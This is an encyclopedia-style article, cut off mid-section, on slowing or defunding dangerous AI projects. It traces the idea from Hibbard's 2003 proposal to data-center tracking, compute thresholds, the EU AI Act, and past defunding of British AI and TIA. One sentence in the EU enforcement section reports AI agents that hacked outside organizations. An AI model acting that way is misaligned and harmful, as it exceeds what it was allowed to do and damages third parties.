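# Slowing or Defunding Dangerous AI Projects Through Monitoring and Lobbying

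## The proposal and where it came from

Slowing or defunding dangerous AI projects through monitoring and lobbying is a strategy for reducing the risks of advanced AI. Its supporters would track who is building such systems, then press governments, funders, investors and companies to cut funding, refuse permits or forbid the work. Most of them worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person, or superintelligence, which far exceeds people at most of those tasks. The strategy needs no technical advance in AI safety, but it depends on other people making decisions that require them to give something up.

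A campaign of this kind has to get through five steps:

1. Someone notices a project and judges it dangerous. The evidence may be a published paper, a funding round, or an estimate of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations).
2. The campaigners persuade someone who controls the project's money, permits or legal standing, such as a grant agency, an investor, a planning board or a legislature.
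3. That person or body takes a decision. It may choose defunding, which means ending or withholding the money a project depends on, whether public grants, private investment or subsidies. It may choose a moratorium, a temporary legal or agreed halt that lifts at a date or when a condition is met. Or it may ban the work outright.
4. Someone enforces the decision. A law or agreement can do this with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which it applies, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure danger.
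5. The campaigners keep the work from moving. Displacement is the share of the stopped work that continues with someone else, somewhere else or under another name.

The usual target today is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its funding comes from many private investors and from capital expenditure (spending on lasting assets, here mostly data centers and chips), so a campaign can't defund it by persuading a single funder, as it could with a university laboratory that depends on one grant agency.

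### A public movement and an agency

Most of these steps appear in a May 2003 argument between Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that hoped to design an AI with benevolent goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) had described the design for the Institute in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) quotes the Institute's prediction that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". He also quotes its view that regulation was unnecessary because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to solve the safety problem.

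Hibbard thought this misjudged who would be in charge. Researchers might have the ideas, but corporations and governments would own the machines and choose their goals. Corporations would pursue profit, and governments would pursue political and military power. He wrote that the dangerous systems would run on $5 billion computers and that the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks hardly mattered. His forecast about ownership has held up well. He argued that only a broad public movement could force these owners to protect everyone's interests, and that the regulation it won had to include an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules.

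Yudkowsky replied by asking for one specific regulation, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe outcome. He said no proponent of AI regulation had yet met this challenge. Three days later, in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) drafted a regulation, warning that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation or law enforcement. It would cover any machine that learns and can perform at least N operations per second. Such a machine would initially have to be trained only to increase human happiness, as measured by software that recognizes happiness in faces, voices and body language. He guessed that N might be 10^15, which is 25 times the speed of the Japanese supercomputer center he used to illustrate a future AI project (4 × 10^13).

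Hibbard's enforcement plan had a strict version and a looser one. Under the strict version, only a government project could build learning machines above the limit, except for harmless applications that inspectors had cleared case by case. Because there were few chip factories, the state could require every powerful chip to detect when it was working inside a large cluster on a single problem, and to stop unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. Police would also cultivate informers among the experts that illegal projects needed. Treaties would extend the system abroad, with an inspectorate modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the looser version, private projects could obtain licenses, but inspectors would work inside their design teams and the designers would bear the burden of proof.

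The draft answers Yudkowsky's challenge on enforcement, but its choice of what to measure is weak. N is a speed, so a slower machine can escape the limit by running for longer. A modern compute threshold closes that gap by counting the total operations used in training. Hibbard also listed events that would upset the plan. One was human-level intelligence on a machine of 10^11 operations per second, ten thousand times below his limit, which monitoring would miss. Another was a rich dictator who bought a million game consoles and hired designers to work in a remote province of Kazakhstan, a clear case of displacement. Hibbard offered no remedy for either, beyond saying that strategy must adapt.

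### The survey's two verdicts

Ten years later, in 2013, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy first circulated a survey of the many proposals of this sort. The journal version, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), explains that goals like Hibbard's are a problem because a machine built to maximize people's satisfaction might alter their brains to make them easier to satisfy. Sotala and Yampolskiy viewed regulation more favorably. Yampolskiy had already proposed review boards for AGI research, modeled on the ones that oversee university experiments on people, with powers ranging from supervision through funding limits to a complete ban. The judge Richard Posner wanted a federal board that could forbid scientific projects posing an undue risk to human survival. Grant Wilson's plan, the most detailed in the survey, was a treaty requiring states to regulate a line of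 research, or temporarily prohibit it, once a body of experts agreed that there was a reasonable level of concern.

All of these require someone to detect the work. Several writers in the survey thought AGI would be easier to develop unnoticed than nuclear weapons. Sotala and Yampolskiy answered that cutting-edge research tends to require major investments, which even modest surveillance might detect. The second view has held up better for frontier developers, who use enormous data centers. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt raised a separate problem that remains unsolved. No clear line divides AGI from narrower AI, so a regulator must decide what counts as dangerous before anyone can show that it is.

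Sotala and Yampolskiy were "generally supportive of regulation", mainly because they considered an arms race among AGI developers one of the worst possible scenarios. They did not claim to know which form of regulation would work. Regulation would need the cooperation of nearly every country and the sympathy of the researchers it regulated, and lobbying by groups with an economic interest in the outcome made its success uncertain.

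Sotala and Yampolskiy were much harder on plans to give up the technology altogether. The writer Bill McKibben had offered precedents, including China's renunciation of seafaring in the 1400s, Japan's of firearms in the 1600s, and the Western abandonment of the pesticide DDT. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that China now has a navy, that Japan fought in the Second World War, and that DDT had reasonable substitutes, while AGI probably has none. James Hughes argued that outlawing a technology only moves it to other countries. Anthony Berglas had wanted to stop the production of more powerful processors and destroy existing ones, but he later told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer thought hardware could be restricted effectively. Gwern Branwen was more hopeful, because advances in chips depend on a small number of expensive factories that no one could build in secret. Sotala and Yampolskiy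 concluded that no general, multi-use technology had ever been given up for good, and that all these proposals were unviable.

Because the verdict is about stopping "for good," it counts against a permanent ban but does little to weaken the case for a moratorium of a year or two. Branwen's point about chip factories would apply to a temporary halt as well as a permanent one.

People in the field had also begun to worry about investment in AI. The opening post of *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, an early thread on the forum LessWrong, imagined that a $15 million investment in the AI company Vicarious set off $450 million of similar projects over ten years, enough for about 1,500 person-years of basic AGI research. One reply estimated that AI-related fields already produced at least 10,000 person-years of work every year. Another argued that no particular project was likely to be the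 one that built a dangerous AGI, and that researchers who knew they were building one would stop, so there would be little warning and no specific group to target. Participants discussed lawful measures, such as persuading programmers to refuse unsafe work, and several rejected sabotage, arguing that it would drive the research into hiding.

### Grace's case for trying

Few people openly advocated the idea when Katja Grace asked why in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022), three months before the 2023 pause letter brought the question to a wide public. She discussed reducing AI funding in general, moving money and people from riskier to safer work, and halting whole categories of research until someone could show they were safe. She wrote that people worried about extinction from AI usually responded to all of this with "of course not", and she went through the reasons she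 had heard.

Grace disputed the view, held by some, that technology cannot be stopped. She quotes Nick Bostrom's account of scientists responding to a proposed funding cut by arguing that if a technology is feasible, someone will build it regardless of one policymaker's scruples. She replied with cases in which concern about safety or ethics had, by her estimate, drastically slowed something valuable, including nuclear energy, human cloning, and vaccines against strep A bacteria. She says US regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Economic incentives can also be too weak to drive development even when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed what mold did to bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace's cases involve narrower technologies than AI, so they do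 not refute Sotala and Yampolskiy on general-purpose ones, but they do show that delays of decades have happened without a world government.

The objection Grace discussed at greatest length is that if careful people slow down, careless ones will arrive first. She answered that whether racing makes sense depends on the payoffs, and she set out three small games between two players. A player who builds loses one unit. In the plain arms race, a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. In the second game, any building destroys everything, and each player loses ten units. In the third, the chance of destruction is 50 percent. The table shows the results for one player, worked out from her rules.

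| Game | Neither builds | Only this player builds | Only the other builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| Building means certain ruin | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| Building means ruin half the time | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

The top row is a collective action problem, in which both players would gain from mutual restraint but each does better by building, whatever the other does. In the middle row, building is never the better choice. In the bottom row, each player does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint can hold if each trusts the other to keep to it. By the same arithmetic, both players build regardless when the chance of ruin is below 45 percent, and neither builds when it is above 90 percent.

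Grace acknowledged making up these numbers. The loss from extinction is surely more than ten times the price of building, and if it is 100 units, the lower tipping point falls from 45 percent to about 8 percent. But players act on the risk they believe in. Grace cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent, a range that includes that tipping point. A developer who believes the risk is 1 percent will think he is in an arms race, even if the true risk is 60 percent. Much of the lobbying therefore has to focus on persuading people how large the danger is.

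Grace thought people were easier to persuade than her colleagues assumed, though she was unsure, and her evidence was mostly conversations, including some with taxi drivers. She was more confident that even clumsy regulators could slow a technology down, because they don't need to understand it to do so, as they would to speed it up, and badly aimed rules delay things every day. That is a fair reply to the 2001 prediction, since a rule can be unworkable as a safety standard and still delay a company by a year. It is a weaker answer to an objection she took from the writer Scott Alexander, that the delay would mostly affect the United States and the friendliest and most careful companies.

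One objection was that a delay of a year or two is not worth having. Grace replied that safety research continues in the meantime, that relations between countries change, and that public opinion can shift fast enough for one year of delay to lead to several more. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* dismisses this kind of reasoning, arguing that supporters of a slowdown, with one exception, cannot name any mechanism by which going slower produces more care. Grace had named some, but it is harder to say whether they work, because each depends on people using the time well, and she did not estimate how often they do. She could "go either way" on whether any near-term intervention was a good idea, tentatively guessed yes, and mainly wanted people to think about it.

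### The lobbying problem

Grace wrote much more about whether people can be convinced than about whether convinced people organize. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why they often don't. When a group wins a favorable law, every member benefits, including those who did nothing. In a large group, one person's contribution barely changes the result, so self-interested members leave the effort to others. In a small group, a single member may gain enough to pay for the whole campaign alone.

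Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $2 billion each and would be worth $100 to each of 200 million people. The public would gain $20 billion, twice what the companies would lose. Any one of the companies could still sensibly spend $50 million to defeat the rule. A citizen who gives $50 to support it has no visible effect on the vote, and if the rule passes, he gets the $100 benefit whether or not he gave.

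This predicts trouble for the strategy at nearly every step. The companies can afford permanent lobbyists. In the United States they or their investors can also finance a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The campaigners have to win each time, because companies that lose in one state can ask Washington for preemption, a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same matter.

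Olson's argument has limits here. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has a large stake, even though his donation is a small share of what is needed, and conviction can move people to act when self-interest would not. A few rich donors, or neighbors who live beside the same building site, can also behave like a small group. Olson's logic suggests that campaigns will do best where a project heavily burdens a few people who can find one another, and worst where the harm is global and uncertain.

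### Measuring a delay

Grace complained of a habit of treating every force in this debate as either nothing or unstoppable, so that a delay which cannot last forever counts as no delay. A simple formula, offered as an illustration and not as an established model, makes the quantities finite:

expected net delay = chance of success × delay imposed × (1 − displacement)

Net delay is the delay imposed on a project, minus the delay lost because work continues elsewhere. If a campaign has a 30 percent chance of stopping a project for 12 months, and 70 percent of the work would continue elsewhere, the expected net delay is 0.30 × 12 × 0.30, or about 1.1 months, where the final 0.30 is the share of work that would not continue elsewhere. Even a 30 percent chance of stopping the project is hard to achieve, because noticing, persuading, deciding and enforcing must all succeed. If each succeeds about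 three times in four, the chance that all four do is roughly 30 percent.

Displacement matters about as much as the odds of winning. Doubling the chance of success to 60 percent raises the estimated delay to about 2.2 months, while halving displacement to 35 percent raises it to about 2.3. The formula also leaves out some effects. Work that moves to a less careful developer may become more dangerous. If a rival is six months behind the leader, stopping the leader delays the whole field by at most about six months. A failed campaign can also speed a project up by convincing a government that the technology is too valuable to leave to others.

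Applying the formula to a real attempt requires knowing who monitored the work, who could stop it, what was stopped and for how long, and what moved elsewhere or was later reversed.

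## Tracking AI projects from the outside

Researchers had surveyed the technical designs of AGI projects for years before anyone tried to list the projects for policymakers. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) counted 45 active projects in 30 countries. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank that Seth Baum directs, repeated the search three years later. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) counted 72 projects in 37 countries.

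### Two lists of AGI projects

Baum worked from published material: eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings, 11 technical surveys, two online lists, and the results of keyword searches in Google and Google Scholar. In 2020 he and his co-authors added Crunchbase, a database of companies and their investors, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They also followed up tips from readers of the first survey. They counted a project as active if it had published any update in the past three years, even a blog post, because the research itself might be private.

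For each project, the survey recorded the type of institution, country, size, stated goals, work on safety, any military connections, and whether it published its code. The survey took stated goals at face value, so most companies are not listed as seeking profit, which they had not given as a goal. Most projects showed no work on safety, and some dismissed the concern.

The surveys did not classify projects by funder. They counted military funding as a military connection, and some entries mention a grant or an investor, but a campaigner would usually have had to find out separately whom to lobby about a project's budget.

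Baum and his colleagues warned that their totals were lower bounds, because they relied on public information and searched mostly in English. The second search found 39 new projects, 24 of which had already been active in 2017. Adding those 24, and one more that had since become inactive, raises the 2017 total from 45 to 70, so the first search had found a little under two-thirds of the projects now known from that year. Of the 39 new projects, 14 came from Crunchbase and 11 from GitHub.

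Six of the projects he missed had no public presence in 2017. Fitzgerald and colleagues inferred that about six active projects might be similarly invisible in 2020. That estimate is probably low, because it is based on projects that later went public and so leaves out any that stayed secret or closed before anyone heard of them.

The 2020 list includes several of today's leading developers: OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft, Baidu, Tencent and Facebook (now Meta). The researchers also checked Alibaba, Amazon and Apple but found no sign of AGI work, so they left them out. Alibaba has since become one of the main Chinese developers of large models. Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral do not appear because they did not exist yet. Several of Anthropic's founders were still working at OpenAI in the summer of 2020, when the researchers collected their data.

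The researchers also excluded projects that worked only on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, unless their stated goal was to build AGI. They did this because experts disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI, and because there were far too many deep learning projects to survey individually. But deep learning is the technique behind all of today's frontier models, so the excluded category contained the most important work.

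The size rankings would also have misled a campaign to defund the biggest AGI projects. The four largest in 2020 were DeepMind, OpenAI, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The last two were academic brain-simulation projects in Lausanne, and neither became a frontier developer.

Fitzgerald and colleagues would have preferred to measure each project's capacity to build AGI, which depends partly on its funding and computing power. Projects often kept those figures private, so the researchers used staff numbers as a rough substitute, though they knew that size was a weak guide to capacity.

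### From projects to buildings

In 2020 the same researchers wrote that AGI might be developed anywhere with enough talent and "modest computing resources". Frontier developers now need so much computing power that their facilities show up in satellite photographs. Outside trackers have turned to counting buildings, power and chips, because even a company that keeps quiet about its goals cannot easily hide a construction site the size of a small town.

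Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI, launched a free database of large AI data centers in November 2025. Its announcement, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, said that the true capacity and progress of these sites had been opaque until then. The December 2026 version of Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how staff find a site and estimate what is inside.

The search for a data center usually starts with a news story, a company announcement or a social media post. Epoch, for example, learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from the *New York Times*. Its staff looked through satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. To tell a data center from a warehouse, they look for rows of cooling units with fans on top, backup generators and an electrical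 substation.

Public records provide some of the remaining information. A data center normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application gives their number and power. It may also contain blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Epoch also uses tax agreements with local governments, companies' own reports, and announcements from grid operators about large new customers.

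The next step is to work out how much computing equipment a building can hold. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment is a good guide to how much power the building can use. At a Google data center in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Using its model, Epoch estimated the towers' cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

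Epoch then converts cooling capacity into the power available for computing and divides by the power each chip needs. Suppose a site can supply 100 megawatts to its computing equipment and each chip draws 1,000 watts. Epoch's general allowance for the rest of the server and the network adds another 74 percent, for a total of 1,740 watts per chip. The site could hold about 57,000 chips.

These estimates are good enough for most purposes. Epoch believes its estimates of a site's computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, but large mistakes do happen. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its staff first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The staff compare several sources where they can. They had six for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with figures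 ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147.

The same method gives a rough estimate of cost. Epoch estimates a capital cost of $38 billion for each gigawatt of computing power, including $26 billion for servers and networks. The $5 billion computers Hibbard wrote about in 2003 would now be fairly small. A campaigner can use such figures to estimate how much a developer has to raise and roughly when, though they do not show who is lending the money.

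Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. Coverage is best in the United States but is expanding abroad. For example, Epoch's *AI data centers* page lists a November 2026 report on Huawei's Horinger site in China. Sites below 100 megawatts are the most likely to be missed, and together they may account for a good deal of capacity.

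Investors and companies also pay for this kind of information. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the research company SemiAnalysis sells companies its own model based on satellite images. SemiAnalysis and Epoch do not always agree. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, Epoch ranks Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth.

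Trackers can sometimes see displacement as it happens. Epoch found that Elon Musk's company xAI had put the gas turbines for Colossus 2, its data center near Memphis, Tennessee, across the state line in Mississippi. TechSpot quotes Epoch as saying this was possibly "to obtain faster regulatory approval". Even if a campaign had persuaded Tennessee to refuse a permit for the turbines, it might have achieved very little.

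### From chips to training runs

Campaigners and regulators mostly care about what a developer trains, and the number of chips limits that. The calculation is simple:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed actually used × time

If a chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second and a training run uses 40 percent of that, ten thousand chips would perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. They would reach 10^25 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, according to outside estimates. Two hundred thousand of the same chips would need about 72 days to perform that much computation.

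The table extends the calculation and adds the power such a cluster would draw, at 1,740 watts per chip.

| Chips | Power | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.7 MW | 289 days | 7.9 years | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 17 MW | 29 days | 289 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 174 MW | 2.9 days | 29 days | 145 days |
| 200,000 | 348 MW | 1.4 days | 14 days | 72 days |

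The assumptions are conservative. Epoch AI lists the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, as 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers, which most frontier training runs probably use. At that speed, the 29 days would fall to about 15 and the 72 to about 37. Either way, one chip now reaches the speed that Hibbard proposed in 2003 as the legal limit for an entire machine. If that limit had become law, regulators would have had to change it many times since.

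The power column helps show which training runs outsiders could detect. A run the size of Grok 4's needs hundreds of megawatts to finish within a few months, and a site that large is hard to miss. A run of 10^25 FLOP, which the European Union uses as a compute threshold, needs only 17 megawatts for a month. Epoch worries about missing sites below 100 megawatts, so a developer could cross the threshold in a building that no outside tracker has noticed.

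### What outsiders cannot see

A perfect map of data centers would show what companies are able to train, but not what they have trained. Epoch AI notes that companies may use the same site for experiments, training, or running finished models for customers. From above, a 200,000-chip cluster that spends 72 days training one very large model looks much like one that spends two weeks training a smaller model and the rest of the time answering users' questions.

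Trackers often do not know who is using a site either. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and Epoch AI says the terms for a given data center are often secret. A defunding campaign may therefore find the building and its owner without learning whose project it is.

The companies behind the leading closed models of 2026 do not publish their training compute. OpenAI had already withheld the figure for GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety. Outsiders have to estimate it from the available hardware and guesses about how long the run took, and an error in either causes a proportional error in the estimate. If a run took 40 days and the estimate assumes 80, the result is double the true figure. An error of that size matters a lot for a model close to a compute threshold, though it may not for one far above it.

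Models that a company uses only internally are even harder to track. Outsiders can test a released model to judge how capable it is, but an unreleased one has no launch date or public test results. A developer could use it for months to write code or do research, and outsiders may learn of it only when the company discloses it, an employee talks, or something goes wrong.

Better algorithms create a different problem, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If they reduce it by a factor of three each year, which is in line with common estimates, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take a ninth as much in two years, or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The 10,000 chips that needed 29 days would then finish in a little over three days, or a developer could take the full 29 days and use about 1,100 chips.

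On the same assumption, a developer could match Grok 4 with less than 10^25 FLOP about three and a half years after its release, because a threefold reduction each year compounds to roughly fiftyfold over that time. The rate is uncertain, and some improvements may only work well at large scale, so the date could be quite wrong. It is much more certain that the compute needed will fall.

A fixed compute threshold is much better at catching the leading AI developers than at keeping everyone else below a level of ability that regulators consider dangerous. Leading developers have so far used better algorithms to build more capable models, so they will probably stay above the threshold. But better algorithms also let other developers reach a dangerous level with less compute. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold to stop them, and each reduction would cover more developers with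 smaller and less visible clusters. This may be tolerable for a moratorium of a year or two, but a ban meant to last for decades would eventually have to cover ordinary computers, unless algorithms also stopped improving.

### Duties to report

Governments can ask companies for much of what outsiders have to guess. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the US government when they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to describe how they protected the model from theft and share the results of safety tests. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to 100,000 of the chips in the table, had to report the clusters' location and computing power. At 40 percent use, a cluster of that size performs 10^26 operations in 29 days, so the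 two thresholds applied to projects of about the same size.

These reports would have answered several questions that trackers cannot, including those about unreleased models. But the order required only reporting and did not create a license that the government could refuse. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule for quarterly reports but had not completed it by then. Trump could end the requirement on his own because Congress had never written it into law.

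The European Union's AI Act is more durable because it is legislation. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk", which the developer must assess and reduce. The European Commission says developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of these models, so in principle it is notified before anyone outside the company can use the model. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026.

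During that year its AI Office relied on talks with the companies, and it still describes talks as its first choice. It now also has powers that the people who compiled the lists and maps lacked. It can demand information, require access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. It can also ask a developer to restrict a model's sale in Europe, withdraw it or recall it.

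The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about 20 on copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* puts the number that received copyright questions at more than 30. The recipients included Chinese companies.

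The safety questions Virkkunen described to Euractiv cover how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. She did not mention training compute. Companies send their answers to the Commission, so campaigners cannot count on seeing them.

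The legal force of the requests is less clear than most accounts suggest. Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information", though he did not find them so simple. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* calls requests under the Act legally binding. Euractiv agrees that companies must answer, but adds that the Commission has to send a second request before it can fine a company for not answering. A developer could probably gain some time by ignoring the first request, but this would annoy its regulator.

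A more serious doubt is whether the Act covers models that are still in testing. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies in such cases, and some argue that it covers only models already on the market (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them once a model got out of the test environment and affected the European market.

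If that reading holds, the Commission may know that a powerful model exists and still have little power over it until it is on sale or has done damage. Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reports Virkkunen's argument that a company which calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. A developer could follow that advice and still use the system in-house. It could also give up European sales and keep training in the United States, which would cost it revenue but would not necessarily delay the project.

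The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, which may be its best source on models that nobody outside the companies developing them has seen. The Office also needs people who can judge what it learns. Virkkunen told TVN24 that models had become so advanced that evaluating them was increasingly hard and took time and rare expertise. She also said the most important thing was to speed up the development of Europe's own foundation models, so that Europe would not depend on American and Chinese ones. Anyone lobbying the Commission to slow frontier AI would therefore have to deal with its aim of building more of it in Europe.

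## Government research programs that lost their funding

The European Commission can fine a frontier developer, but it can't cut off the developer's budget, because the money comes from elsewhere. A government that funds research itself can simply stop paying, as the British and US governments have done with several disputed programs.

### British AI after the Lighthill report

British universities lost much of their public funding for AI in the 1970s because the people who controlled the budget thought the research was failing, not because they thought it was dangerous.

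The Science Research Council was then the main funder of British university science, and its head, Brian Flowers, had to decide which AI projects to support. According to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, Flowers asked for an outside opinion from Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge professor famous for his work on fluid flow. Lighthill, who claimed no previous acquaintance with AI, says in *Artificial Intelligence* that he agreed only to describe how the field looked to "a lay person after two months" of reading and talking to researchers.

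Lighthill's best-known complaint was that methods which worked on small puzzles failed on real problems, because the number of possibilities grew too fast. If a program must choose one of ten actions at each step, there are 100,000 possible sequences after five steps and 100 billion billion after twenty. He approved of industrial automation and of using computers to study the brain, but thought little of the robot building meant to connect the two.

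Britain's Science Research Council published James Lighthill's survey of AI in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), along with comments from four other scientists, including Donald Michie, whose robotics work at Edinburgh was at risk. The Council's support for AI then shrank to a few universities, and Edinburgh's main robot project ended.

The cut lasted about ten years. In 1983 the British government, worried by a Japanese plan to build a new generation of computers, launched the Alvey Programme, a £350 million effort shared with industry. The programme funded AI research again, under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems".

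Some of the work had also moved abroad. Geoffrey Hinton, who earned his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1978, had trouble finding research funding in Britain and left for the United States, where he did some of the early work behind deep learning. He might have left anyway, but his career shows that a funding cut in one country can do little to slow a field.

The person who signed the budget had ordered the criticism himself, so no campaign had to reach him. The reason he was given, poor results, also did not last long, because a funder who stops paying over poor results has good reason to start again when they improve.

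### Total Information Awareness

Thirty years later, outsiders did succeed in getting a US program defunded. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began work on Total Information Awareness (TIA), a system for spotting terrorist plots in large collections of data. IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA* lists credit card, medical, travel and police records among its intended sources. John Poindexter, a retired admiral, headed the office in charge, and his part in the Iran–Contra scandal of the 1980s added to concern about the program.

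When controversy over Total Information Awareness broke out in late 2002, a senior Pentagon official told the press that the program would receive $10 million in 2003, while other reports gave more than $100 million. The Congressional Research Service explained in *Total Information Awareness Programs* (2003) that the $10 million covered only the work of joining the parts into one system. DARPA was spending another $137.5 million that year on the 16 research programs that would supply those parts. A campaigner who relied on the official figure would therefore have targeted only about 7 percent of the money.

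Civil liberties groups publicly attacked the program, and Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, took up the matter in Congress. He first proposed an amendment to the 2003 spending bill that required a detailed report on TIA by May 20, 2003, and would cut off its funding if none arrived. The amendment also barred the use of TIA against Americans. The ACLU welcomed it but said Congress had to go further. The Pentagon meanwhile changed the program's name from "Total Information Awareness" to "Terrorism Information Awareness".

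In July 2003 the House and Senate disagreed over DARPA's TIA program in the 2004 defense budget. The House text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), restricted only deployment, so DARPA could have continued the research. The Senate text, printed there six days later, denied money for the research itself at any federal department. In *Senate Should Restore TIA Funding*, Rosenzweig, Scardaville and Nguyen (2003), writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected that the Senate was killing a potentially valuable tool before anyone had finished studying it.

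That was a reasonable complaint, but DARPA's case weakened when critics discovered that Poindexter's office was also paying for a website where people could bet on future terrorist attacks. Wyden told Government Executive that this gave him another reason to keep pressing (*Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness*, 2003).

Congress adopted the Senate's position in September. President George W. Bush supported TIA, but *Congress Kills TIA Program* (Mark, 2003) reported that he would probably sign the bill anyway. According to Vote Smart's *Terrorism Information Awareness bill*, the bill provided $369.2 billion for the Defense Department, and the Pentagon had requested $169.2 million for the TIA research programs. To save them, Bush would have had to veto more than 2,000 times as much military spending during a war in Iraq. Other scientists also had little reason to fight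 the bill, which slightly increased funding for basic defense research, according to the Computing Research Association.

The final text is in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003). Congress closed Poindexter's office immediately but let DARPA keep four of the office's projects, on war games, early signs of biological attack, and the translation of foreign speech and text. The ban covered TIA, its components and "any successor program", whichever federal agency paid for it, which should have prevented the work from moving to another program or agency.

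However, the same section made an exception for "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence, which Congress funded through a classified part of the budget. Agencies could use the tools only abroad or against non-US citizens. Fox News reported, partly from comments by Senate aides, that the negotiators had moved some of the TIA software to other agencies this way. Secrecy News (2003) pointed to Novel Intelligence from Massive Data, a similar data-mining program that the intelligence agencies already ran. Because the budget was secret, outsiders could not work out how much of TIA survived.

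Whether this counts as a success depends on what the campaigners feared. In *Congress to Eliminate “Total Information Awareness”* (2003), the Office of Senator Ron Wyden described TIA as a threat to the privacy of American citizens, and the exception still protected them, at least on paper. People who want to stop a dangerous AI project usually object to anyone having the technology. For them, the same result would be close to a defeat, because the research would continue where nobody could watch it.

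### The pause on gain-of-function research

Virologists sometimes alter a virus to learn what would make it more dangerous, for example by enabling it to spread through the air between mammals. Critics call these experiments gain-of-function research and worry that an altered virus could escape. The argument became public in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between ferrets.

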